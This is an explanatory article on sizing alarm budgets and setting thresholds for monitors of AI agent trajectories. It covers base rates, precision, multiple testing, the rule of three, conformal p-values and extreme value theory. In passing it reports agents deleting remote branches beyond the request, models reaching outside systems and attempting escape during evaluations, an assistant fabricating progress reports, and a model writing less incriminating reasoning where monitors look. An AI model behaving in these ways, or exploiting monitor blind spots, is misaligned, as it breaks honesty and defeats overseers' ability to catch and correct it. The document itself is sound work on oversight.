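# Alarm budgets and multiple testing when monitoring millions of AI agent trajectories

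## How monitoring turns agent activity into alarms

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's databases. A trajectory is the full record of one run: the instructions the agent received, its written reasoning where visible, the actions it took and the results that came back. Most trajectories contain ordinary work, but in a few the agent deletes files nobody asked it to delete, uses a password it came across, or sends data somewhere it should not go.

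Companies that run agents at scale use monitors to find the few trajectories in which an agent misbehaves. A monitor is a model or a rule that reads all or part of a trajectory and gives it a suspicion score. People can read only a small fraction of what monitors read. In 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, scanned about 481 million transcripts for cases in which a model had broken into outside systems. The first pass flagged 9.2 million, and even those went to a model for review. A company with 10 million trajectories a day, 10 of them bad, and staff for 500 human reviews a day would face the same problem. The number of alarms that people can review properly in a given period is the alarm budget. What a company catches depends on how good its monitors are, how rare the misbehavior is, how many tests the monitors run and how large the alarm budget is.

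### One trajectory, from action to decision

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a safeguard in the company's coding agent, includes several examples adapted from an internal log of agent mishaps. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a software project). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a search pattern to match them and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

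A monitor that reads this trajectory gives it a score based on the vague request and the irreversible deletion, say 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score has no effect until the operator compares it with a threshold. The trajectory is flagged if the threshold is 0.90, but if it is 0.95, nobody at the company ever looks at it.

Flags rarely go straight to a person. Slower filters that use more computing power first re-examine the flagged trajectories and discard the flags that seem mistaken. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a chain, which the company runs on its own research. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and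 the whole sequence of events. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI estimates that all this monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models themselves.

A flag that reaches a person is an alarm. The person reads the record and decides what to do. In the case of the branches, they might ask the user, restore what the agent deleted, or close the case as harmless. Reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags on defective training environments as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. OpenAI expects its paged teams to pause the flagged activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is false.

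### Before, during or after the action

Whether an alarm can prevent damage depends on when the monitor reads the record. Auto mode, the safeguard in Anthropic's coding agent, checks risky actions before they run. It returns a blocked action to the agent with the reason for the block, and the agent usually finds a safer route. The software hands approvals back to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most false positives therefore lead to one retry and need no human attention. The drawback is a check and a short wait at each risky step.

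Monitoring can also run asynchronously while the agent keeps working, so a stop may come after the harmful step. The monitor may instead read finished trajectories hours or weeks later, when it can take the whole record into account but can no longer prevent anything. Anthropic had generally monitored its evaluations of new models after the fact, using automated reviews of a sample of transcripts. After finding that models had reached real computer systems during some of these evaluations, it built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

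*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, ties the need for fast detection to the stakes of an agent's actions, how easy they are to reverse, and what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping a memory between sessions. A review the next morning is soon enough for a bad draft in a test environment, but too late to stop a bank transfer.

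### What a flag does in a product

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a documentation page for outside developers, describes an asynchronous monitoring system. The system examines an agent's reasoning and actions to check whether it is interpreting its user's instructions properly when a mistake would be harmful, such as when handling sensitive data or making destructive changes.

The effect of a flag depends on how the customer's software connects to the model. Software that uses the Responses API can preserve a conversation's context from one request to the next through any of several mechanisms. The monitoring system can then recognize the next request as part of the same conversation and block it. If the software uses none of these mechanisms, the system still reads the requests and can send an alert, but it cannot stop the conversation automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*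 (2026), the safety report on the monitored model, explains that these requests carry no lasting identifier, so the system cannot join them into a complete trajectory. The monitoring does not cover the Chat Completions API, a second interface.

When the system blocks a request before the answer begins, the customer's software receives an error with the code "misalignment_policy_violation". OpenAI tells developers to send no further actions for that conversation, to avoid automatic retries, to keep the records, and to have the user or operator compare what the agent did with what they wanted. A conversation stopped this way cannot resume. In some of OpenAI's own products, the user can read an explanation and let the agent continue, though OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* advises anyone who is unsure to leave the task stopped. Customers can also have alerts sent to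 their own servers. Each alert contains only an identifier, which the customer uses to look up a category of concern and the requests involved. The category can be missing, for instance when the customer's contract bars OpenAI from retaining data.

OpenAI treats a flag as a reason for someone to check what the agent did, not as proof that the user broke a rule or that the agent went against its instructions. A field in the alert can confirm that the system registered a block, but the agent may not have stopped, and stopping doesn't undo what it has already done. The lack of a flag also proves little because monitoring can miss things, and OpenAI tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise allows a monitor to determine that a case meets the rule for escalation, but not to judge the case itself. A company that reported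 its flags as incidents would include false alarms in the count.

### Counting the errors

In statistics, a "positive" is a case that the test flags, even if the result is bad news. A false positive is a harmless trajectory that the monitor flags, and a false negative is a bad trajectory that it misses. Suppose a company runs a monitor over 10,000 trajectories and then has experts read every one.

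| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all trajectories that contain the misbehavior, 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Recall, which statisticians also call power, is the share of bad trajectories that the monitor flags, 80 in 100, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless trajectories that the monitor flags, 99 in 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged trajectories that are bad, 80 in 179, or about 45%.

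People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are false. Here the monitor flags only 1% of harmless trajectories, but more than half of its flags are false. Harmless trajectories outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so the 1% that are wrongly flagged outnumber the four fifths of bad trajectories that the monitor catches. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, determines how much of the reviewers' time goes to false alarms.

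Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so neither number means much without the other. In Anthropic's first published test of auto mode, the full system blocked 0.4% of benign actions and let through 17% (about 9) of the 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. A sample that small is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

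In daily operation, reviewers see only the flagged column of the table. The 20 bad trajectories in the unflagged column look just like the 9,801 harmless ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore calls for people to judge flagged cases to estimate false alarms, and to read a sample of unflagged cases to estimate misses.

### P-values and the price of many tests

A suspicion score of 0.93 has no fixed meaning, since one monitor might give it to one trajectory in ten and another to one in a million. Statisticians put such scores on a common scale by converting them to p-values. A trajectory's p-value is the probability that a harmless trajectory would get a score at least as high. The assumption that nothing is wrong, in this case that the trajectory is harmless, is called the null hypothesis.

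To estimate it, the operator needs a calibration set, a collection of trajectories with known labels. If 25 of 5,000 harmless trajectories in the set score 0.93 or more, the p-value is about 25/5,000, or 0.005. A rule that flags every trajectory with a p-value of 0.01 or less will then flag about 1% of harmless trajectories, whatever the monitor's raw scores look like. This holds only while the harmless trajectories of today resemble those in the set. (Where evidence builds up step by step during a run, statisticians often prefer e-values, non-negative measures of evidence whose average is at most 1 when nothing is wrong.)

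A p-value is not the probability that a trajectory is harmless. It is calculated by comparison with harmless trajectories alone, so it doesn't account for how common bad ones are. The monitor in the table works at the 1% level, but a trajectory it flags still has a 55% chance of being harmless. A high p-value doesn't show that a trajectory is harmless either, since the table includes 20 bad trajectories that the monitor missed.

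A test at the 1% level wrongly flags about one harmless trajectory in a hundred, which is tolerable for a single test. On 1,000 harmless trajectories, the same test will produce an average of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 false flags, and usually between 4 and 16. If the scores are independent, the chance of getting no false flags is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A result that would be surprising in one test is therefore almost certain to occur at least once in a thousand tests, which statisticians call the multiple testing problem.

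The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerated error by the number of tests. Testing each of the 1,000 trajectories at the 0.001% level keeps the chance of any false flag to at most 1%. This lowers recall, because a bad trajectory must look more suspicious than 99,999 in 100,000 harmless ones to be flagged. A less strict remedy accepts some false flags and limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false.

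Tests also accumulate where people don't think of them as separate tests. The 0.4% false-block rate that Anthropic measured is per action. If a monitor checks each of 100 harmless actions in a session, independent errors at that rate would give a 33% chance of at least one false block. Errors within a session probably cluster, which would lower the figure, but it would still be far above 0.4%. Adding a second monitor or more forbidden behaviors also adds tests, which raises the chance of a false alarm.

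### Three questions for the same monitors

So far we have asked whether a single trajectory is bad. The answer determines whether to stop the agent or call a person, and a mistake either wastes a review or lets a bad trajectory through.

A company may instead want to know whether the rate of bad trajectories has changed, for example after it releases a new model, which doesn't require judging any single trajectory. Suppose the number of bad trajectories in the table doubles to 200 in 10,000. The monitor now flags 160 of them and 98 harmless ones, so total flags rise from 179 to 258. That is an increase of only 44%, even though misbehavior doubled, because the number of false positives stayed almost the same. An analyst who knows the false positive rate can correct for this.

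A shift in the monitor's error rates is harder to correct for. In an OpenAI simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor detects misbehavior equally well in both models, Astra behaves better. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company's monitoring reads, so part of the drop could come from lower recall. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so some real improvement seems likely, but the flag counts alone don't show how much.

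A threshold is little help in discovering which kinds of bad behavior exist, because someone must already have decided what the monitor should score. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) instead used reasoning models to find ordinary ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, assess whether the assistant had done something to cause it, and group the findings by theme. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's written rules for its models. In one, the assistant promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and then made up progress reports. In another, it added the same offer to nearly every message until the user told it to stop.

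This kind of search produces a list of behaviors but gives little information about how common each one is, because it starts from conversations that went badly. It also tends to miss failures that leave the user content. Comparing models across the list reintroduces the multiple testing problem. If analysts test 40 kinds of behavior at the 5% level, two identical models would appear to differ on two of them on average. Sheahan used the 5% level to compare ChatGPT models, and the reported differences remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

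## Base rates and the size of an alarm budget

In the table of 10,000 trajectories, one in a hundred was bad, but serious misbehavior can be far rarer. Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts and found four incidents across seven runs, or about one run in 69 million. This is not a base rate for agents at work, because the transcripts came mostly from testing and training and the search looked for only one kind of misbehavior. One in a million is still a reasonable rate to use in calculations. It is the rate at the company with 10 million trajectories a day, 10 of which are bad.

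### From the base rate to precision

Write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Among N trajectories there are Nπ bad ones, of which the monitor flags Nπr, and N(1 − π) harmless ones, of which it flags N(1 − π)f. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The evidence here is a flag.

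Suppose the company's monitor has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, both better than the monitor in the table. Each day it flags 9 of the 10 bad trajectories and about 10,000 of the other 9,999,990. Its precision is 9 in 10,009, or 0.09%, so reviewers would open about 1,100 flagged trajectories to find each bad one.

The same rule is often easier to use with odds:

odds that a flag is correct = π/(1 − π) × r/f

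The ratio r/f is 900 here, so the monitor is 900 times as likely to flag a bad trajectory as a harmless one. A flag is therefore strong evidence, but it raises the odds that a trajectory is bad only from one in a million to about one in 1,100. For half of the flags to be correct, the ratio would have to be about a million. Perfect recall would raise the ratio only to 1,000, while halving the false positive rate would double it. Any large gain in precision must therefore come from fewer false positives.

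### Working back from 500 reviews

The company can also start from its alarm budget, B, and ask what false positive rate it can afford. The flags must not outnumber the reviews, so N(πr + (1 − π)f) can be at most B, which gives

f ≤ (B − Nπr) / (N(1 − π))

With 500 reviews and 9 true flags, the limit is 491/9,999,990, or 4.9 in 100,000. If the monitor caught nothing at all, the limit would be 5.0 in 100,000. Harmless traffic alone practically determines the workload, and if that traffic doubles while the staff stays the same, the tolerable rate halves. The limit applies to whole trajectories. A monitor that scores each of 100 actions separately runs a billion tests a day, and if every false flag went to a reviewer, it could afford only 5 in 10 million per action. (Proving that a monitor meets such a limit takes a very large calibration set.)

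*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) assumes that a security analyst handles 12 alerts an hour. At that pace, the 500 reviews take about 42 hours, a day's work for five or six people. Agent trajectories can take much longer to read. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. At half an hour per case, 500 reviews would occupy about 31 people full time.

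A company could leave the threshold where it is and read 500 of the 10,009 flags at random. It would find 0.45 bad trajectories a day on average. The monitor would still have 90% recall, but the company would catch only 4.5% of the bad trajectories.

### What a stricter threshold costs

Raising the threshold is a better way to cut the flags to 500, but it also misses some bad trajectories. A toy model illustrates how many it might miss. Suppose the scores of harmless and bad trajectories follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the mean for bad trajectories is 3 standard deviations higher. The threshold then determines both the false positive rate and the false negative rate.

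| False positive rate | False flags a day | Recall | Bad trajectories flagged a day, of 10 | Flags per bad trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 46% | 4.6 | 2,200 |
| 5 in 100,000 | 500 | 19% | 1.9 | 270 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 4% | 0.4 | 26 |

At the threshold that fits the budget, the company catches about two of the ten, eight times as many as it would find by reading a random 500 of the 10,000 flags in the first row. A stricter threshold, with ten false flags a day, would leave reviewers few flags to read but would miss 96% of the misbehavior.

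In this model, a monitor with 90% recall at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would need a gap of about 4.4 standard deviations between the average scores of harmless and bad trajectories, and its recall would still be 68% at a rate of 5 in 100,000. The model is only illustrative, because real scores need not follow bell curves. If half of the bad trajectories score above every harmless one, recall can stay at 50% or more however low the false positive rate has to be. Recall at strict thresholds depends on how the highest-scoring harmless trajectories compare with the bad ones, and ordinary test results provide little information about that.

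Monitors are often summarized by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The toy monitor has a high AUC, 0.98. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.95 and 0.99 for its monitors of agents' actions on two kinds of misuse. It also reports recall at a false positive rate of up to 10%, which it calls a fixed audit budget. With 10 million trajectories a day, a 10% rate would produce a million false flags a day. The toy monitor would have 96% recall at that rate, but only 19% at the rate that fits the company's alarm budget.

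Pramod and colleagues avoid F1, a score that combines precision and recall, because it changes with the share of harmful cases, and misuse is rarer in the world than in a benchmark. About two thirds of the cases in one part of their benchmark are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate would have 95% precision there, but at a base rate of one in a million, only about one in 110,000 of its flags would be correct.

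### The argument from intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem a quarter of a century earlier. Intrusion detection systems read logs or network traffic and raise an alarm when something looks like an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Stefan Axelsson argued that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit how useful these systems can be. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of judging a test by its error rates while ignoring how rare the condition is. In his example, a medical test is 99% accurate and the disease affects one person in 10,000, so someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

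Axelsson's fuller account, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagines a small site with a few dozen workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users, which together produce a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting 10 records, and a single security officer who probably had other duties. The base rate is 2 in 100,000, twenty times that of the company with the agents. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a more realistic recall of 70%, precision at that rate is 58%.

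Axelsson treated each run of ten records as one event, which gave 100,000 events a day. A false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would therefore produce only one false alarm a day. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 100 false alarms a day alongside at most two real ones, for a precision of about 2%. Axelsson thought that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off, even though an officer might seem able to get through that many alarms.

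Unlike the arithmetic, the claim about the officer is empirical, and Axelsson knew of no experiments on it in computer security. He relied on studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and large ships, and took these studies to indicate that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false.

He then compared his standard with published tests of detectors. Anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual, had false positive rates at least ten times too high. The best signature detectors, which look for known patterns of attack, came close to the standard. But he doubted that these results would carry over to real networks, partly because the harmless traffic in the largest test had varied little. He also admitted that his base rate was a guess and that he had treated all intrusions as one kind. He wrote that as much work remained to prove that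 detectors could not meet the standard as to prove that they could.

For the company with 10 million trajectories, a monitor would need a false positive rate of 1 in 2 million to meet the same standard of 58% precision at 70% recall. That is a hundred times stricter than the limit set by the 500 reviews, and the toy monitor's recall at that rate would be 3%. Whether a company should aim for high precision, or only for few enough flags to review in a working day, depends on how well reviewers spot harmful trajectories when nearly everything they read is harmless.

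### What later work changed

Later researchers have mostly confirmed the arithmetic. In *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability* (2006), Gu, Fogla and colleagues scored detectors from 0 to 1 by how much of the uncertainty about whether an event is an intrusion their output removes. At a base rate of 1 intrusion in 100,000 events, a detector that wrongly flags 10% of normal events and misses 10% of intrusions scores 0.14. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% raises the score to 0.31, while cutting the miss rate to 1% raises it only to 0.18.

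*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that the developers of a machine-learning detector for malicious commands got far more false positives than they had expected and only later traced them to the base rate. Unlike Axelsson, they would rather accept the false positives and employ analysts to sift them than tighten the detector and miss attacks.

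Erbacher, of the US Army Research Laboratory, calculated how many analysts it might take to review the alarms. His example was an organization that received 2.5 terabytes of network traffic a day in 2011, or about 120 million packets (the small units in which networks carry data) an hour. A detector with false positives on 0.37% of packets, close to the best published results, would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alerts an hour, the organization would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. He judged that the best false positive rates had improved at most tenfold in the nearly twenty years since Axelsson wrote, while data volumes had grown by more than that.

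The total is so large partly because Erbacher counts packets and assumes each false alarm is examined separately. He acknowledges that counting whole sessions would reduce the problem and that software might remove duplicate alerts before anyone sees them. A trajectory is much larger than a packet, so monitoring agents starts with far fewer tests and far more evidence in each.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* instead analyzes policies for how long to wait before responding to signals, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them makes the detector useless. The more fundamental objection was to the idea that any particular false positive rate is required.

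### Fixing the workload or weighing the harm

So far the company has set its threshold by workload, picking the lowest one that produces no more than 500 flags. This rule is simple and guarantees that somebody can read every flag. But it ignores how much harm a miss could do, so an agent that might leak a customer database gets the same threshold as one that might misfile a document.

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected to fixed requirements such as Axelsson's and chose the threshold with the lowest expected cost. The cost of a false alarm includes the responder's time and the disruption to users during the investigation. The cost of a miss is the damage an intruder does before anyone notices. Let C be the second cost divided by the first. If the operator responds to every alarm and to nothing else, the expected cost per session, measured in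 false alarms, is

C(1 − r)π + (1 − π)f

The first term is the cost of misses and the second the cost of false alarms. Ulvila and Gaffney also allow for two other policies, ignoring all alarms and treating every session as an intrusion. Their example uses a detector modeled on one from a 1998 US military evaluation and treats a miss as 500 times as costly as a false alarm. For base rates between 1 and 2 in a million, the setting with the lowest cost had a false positive rate of 5 in 100,000 and a recall of 66%. At the evaluation's base rate, 43 attacks in 660,000 sessions, a looser setting had the lowest cost, with a false positive rate of 15 in 100,000 and a recall of 72%. For base rates below about 7 in 100 million, ignoring all alarms had the lowest cost.

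At the first of these settings, between 1% and 3% of alarms are real, which is about the level at which Axelsson expected people to stop caring. The calculation still favors responding to every alarm, because one catch makes up for 500 false alarms. Unlike Axelsson, Ulvila and Gaffney assume that the responder handles the hundredth false alarm as well as the first. The calculation would need to include reviewers' actual error rates before anyone relied on it.

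The cost rule can also be applied to a single trajectory, which is worth reviewing if the probability that it is bad, multiplied by the harm that a review would prevent, exceeds the cost of the review. Suppose, using invented figures, that a review costs $50 and a catch prevents $1 million of harm on average. Then any trajectory with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being bad is worth reviewing.

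In the toy model, a bad trajectory is e^(3s − 4.5) times as likely as a harmless one to get a score s standard deviations above the harmless average. To lift a base rate of one in a million to 1 in 20,000, this ratio must reach 50, which takes a score of about 2.8. At that threshold the false positive rate is about 2.5 in 1,000 and recall is 58%. The company would spend about $1.3 million a day on about 25,000 reviews and prevent $5.8 million of harm. With 500 reviews it would spend $25,000 and prevent $1.9 million. The first 500 reviews prevent far more harm per dollar, but the other 24,500 still prevent about three times as much harm as they cost. Weighing the harm can therefore justify a larger budget, but it can also justify a smaller one. If a catch prevented only $10,000 of harm, the company should stop after about 70 reviews a day.

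The calculation should use the chance that the last review finds a bad trajectory, because the average over all reviews can mislead. With a budget of 500, about one flag in 270 is bad on average, but a trajectory that only just crosses the threshold has about a 1 in 770 chance of being bad. At $50 a review, stopping there makes sense only if catching a bad trajectory is worth about $38,000. A company that chooses 500 reviews because that is what its staff can handle is implicitly assuming that a missed bad trajectory costs it that much.

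Gu and colleagues object that security costs are often subjective, so a threshold based on them can't be an objective measure of a detector. This is a good reason to compare detectors in other ways, but a weaker reason to set thresholds without costs, since choosing a fixed workload also implies a judgment about them. A rough cost estimate is enough to show whether the budget is wrong by a factor of two or of fifty. Only harm that a review can still prevent is relevant, and that may be very little if the agent finished hours ago.

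Hiring takes time, however, and 25,000 reviews of half an hour each would take nearly 1,600 people. A company might use the cost rule to decide how many reviewers to hire, or how much to spend on automated screening that reduces their work. It might use the workload rule to set today's threshold for its current staff.

Harm also differs between deployments. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, complain that companies choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk. They want heavier monitoring for an agent that runs compliance checks on loan applications than for one that summarizes meetings. Suppose a tenth of the company's trajectories are high-stakes and contain 5 of the 10 bad ones. If all 500 reviews go to that tenth, the toy monitor can flag 5 in 10,000 of its trajectories, which gives a recall of 39%. It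 then catches 1.9 high-stakes cases a day, compared with 0.9 under a single threshold for everything. The total number of catches hardly changes, because the company no longer catches any low-stakes cases.

### One group of reviewers, several uses

Besides flags on single trajectories, reviewers have to check change alarms, which warn that misbehavior has become more common in some group of trajectories, such as those of one customer or one model version. To find out whether the change is real, they read a batch of trajectories from the group, perhaps 50. If the company watches 1,000 groups and each produces a false change alarm once in 1,000 days on average, there will be about one false alarm a day, which takes 50 reviews to check. If the company divided its traffic into 10,000 groups and kept the same settings, there would be about 10 a day, and the 500 reviews needed to check them would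 use up the entire budget.

Random audits are reviews of trajectories picked without regard to their scores. At 50 reviews a day and a base rate of one in a million, they would find a bad trajectory about once in 55 years, so they are useless for catching misbehavior this rare. They are useful for estimating how much misbehavior the monitor misses, and they could reveal a common kind that the monitor doesn't flag.

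If the company reserves 50 reviews a day for change alarms and 50 for audits, 400 remain for single trajectories. In the toy model, recall falls from 18.7% to 17.3%, a loss of about one bad trajectory a week. The loss is small because the company gives up the reviews least likely to find a bad trajectory. On a busy day, a manager will be tempted to drop the audits first, because a flagged trajectory is far more likely to be bad than a random one. The company therefore has to set aside the audits' share in advance and protect it.

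*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by risk level and time period. When the load exceeds that maximum, the system should slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or bring in more reviewers. The framework also proposes adding known failures to the stream to test whether reviewers notice them. At 20 a day, these tests would use 4% of the company's alarm budget.

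## Setting a threshold for very rare false positives

To stay within 500 reviews a day, the company with 10 million trajectories needs a threshold that no more than about 5 in 100,000 harmless trajectories will cross. It runs the monitor over a calibration set of harmless trajectories, sorts the scores and sets the threshold near the top of the list. If the monitor scores every step, the company uses the highest score in each trajectory, because a single high score is enough to raise a flag.

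The obvious method is to match the target rate in the sample. Five in 100,000 equals 3 in 60,000, so with 60,000 harmless trajectories the company would set the threshold so that three of them score above it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method 1,000 times with a target of 5%. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true false positive rate within the target. The company would do worse, exceeding its budget about 65% of the time, because its threshold depends on the few highest scores in the sample, which vary a lot by chance.

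### The rule of three

It is safer to use a threshold that none of the harmless trajectories in the set crosses. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance that n independent harmless trajectories all stay below the threshold is (1 − f)ⁿ. When this chance is under 5%, a result of no flags would be surprising, so the company can rule out a rate of f or more with 95% confidence. The limit is the value of f for which

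n × log(1 − f) = log 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small f, log(1 − f) is close to −f. So f is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To get a bound of 5 in 100,000, the company needs about 60,000 harmless trajectories with no flags.

In the exact form, α is the highest acceptable false positive rate and δ is the accepted risk that the true rate is higher:

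n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With α at 5 in 100,000, n must be at least 59,914 if δ is 5% and at least 92,102 if δ is 1%. The formula also applies if the company puts the threshold at the set's highest score. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that if the highest score can't give the guarantee, no lower score can, so a set smaller than the minimum doesn't support any threshold.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) audited agent monitors and had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration on one set of web tasks. Setting a threshold requires 29 such cases for a 10% false positive rate and 59 for a 5% rate, so Gao's procedure set the threshold to infinity and the monitor flagged nothing. A monitor that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero, but Gao reported the result as a failure to find a threshold.

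Setting the threshold at the top of the list is cautious, but it lowers recall. On average the true false positive rate would be 1 in 60,000, or about 170 false flags a day, when the company could handle 500. The toy monitor has 12.5% recall at this rate, compared with 19% at the full budget. With a larger sample of 600,000 harmless trajectories, the company could let 20 of them score above the threshold and still be 95% confident of staying within the budget. Recall would then rise to about 16%.

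The company's agents produce 60,000 trajectories in less than nine minutes, but its reviewers would need 120 days to read them and find out whether they are all harmless.

### Conformal p-values

The same calibration set can also give every new trajectory a p-value. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start with a monitor that had no access to the calibration set during its training. They score the n harmless cases in the set, then score the new case and count how many of the n scores are at least as suspicious. The conformal p-value is

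p = (1 + that count) / (n + 1)

For the score of 0.93 in the earlier example, this gives 26/5,001 instead of the simple estimate of 25/5,000. The 1 added to each number counts the new trajectory. If that trajectory is harmless and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 5,001, so its chance of landing in the top 26 is 26/5,001. This argument works however the monitor calculates its scores.

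The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration trajectories, and a trajectory gets it by scoring higher than all of them. With 5,000 calibration trajectories, that is about 2 in 10,000, four times the rate of 5 in 100,000 that the company can handle. Reaching a p-value of 5 in 100,000 takes at least 19,999 calibration trajectories, however blatant the misbehavior. A Bonferroni correction that limits the chance of any false flag in a day to 1% would require p-values of one in a billion, which takes nearly a billion calibration trajectories.

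The rule of three requires 60,000 trajectories rather than 20,000 because it gives a stronger guarantee. Conformal p-values are valid on average over the calibration sets a company might draw, but a company has only one. If many companies each drew 19,999 harmless trajectories and set the threshold at the top score, their false positive rates would average 5 in 100,000. About 37% of the companies would exceed that rate, and about one in seven would exceed twice that rate. Bates and colleagues therefore also offer stricter p-values, which are valid for all but a chosen fraction of calibration sets. At 95% confidence, the smallest of these is about 6/n, so the company would need about 120,000 trajectories. This is double the number from the rule of three because the guarantee covers every possible threshold at once.

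Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared the two kinds of guarantee on monitors of mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations. Both kept false alarms within the guaranteed limits. The guarantee that holds on average allowed a looser threshold, which caught more of the incorrect solutions. But these tests used limits such as 5% and 10%, for which a few hundred examples are plenty. For a company that will use one threshold on 10 million trajectories a day, the stronger guarantee is worth the extra data.

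### Extrapolating beyond the calibration set

Extreme value theory makes it possible to set a strict threshold with less data. Statisticians use it for problems such as choosing the height of sea dikes, which must hold back waves higher than any on record. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017) apply it to alarm thresholds in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, because a method that only counts n past cases can't assign a probability below 1/(n + 1).

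Suppose the company has 5,000 harmless trajectories. It first picks a fairly high score t, say the one that 100 of them exceed, and measures how far above t each of the 100 lies. To these excesses it fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a family of curves that approximates the upper tail of most common distributions. The curve has a scale σ and a shape γ. A positive γ means a heavy tail, zero means an exponential one, and a negative γ means that scores have an upper limit. The company can then calculate the score z that a harmless trajectory will exceed with probability q:

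z = t + (σ/γ) × ((qn/k)^(−γ) − 1)

In this example, n is 5,000 and k, the number of excesses, is 100. For q of 5 in 100,000, qn/k is 1/400, so the company is estimating an event 400 times rarer than exceeding t. If γ is 0, the formula becomes t + σ log 400, or about 6σ above t. If γ is 0.2, the threshold is 11.6σ above t.

With 100 excesses, the standard error of γ is about 0.1, which is too large to reliably distinguish 0 from 0.2. If the company assumes γ is 0 and it is actually 0.2, there will be about 3,900 false flags a day instead of 500. If γ is actually −0.2, no harmless trajectory can reach the threshold, so the threshold is stricter than necessary. Lowering t would provide more excesses and make the estimate steadier, but it would also bring in more ordinary scores, which the tail approximation may not fit. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke,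 Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) describes this trade-off.

The method also assumes that the scores are independent and come from a fixed distribution, and that the tail continues smoothly beyond the data. The last assumption is doubtful for agents. If 1 in 10,000 harmless trajectories is an authorized security test, in which an agent has permission to try to break into its owner's system, a sample of 5,000 has a 61% chance of containing none. The scores of ordinary coding tasks would then give no sign that these tests exist, but the tests could add 1,000 false flags a day.

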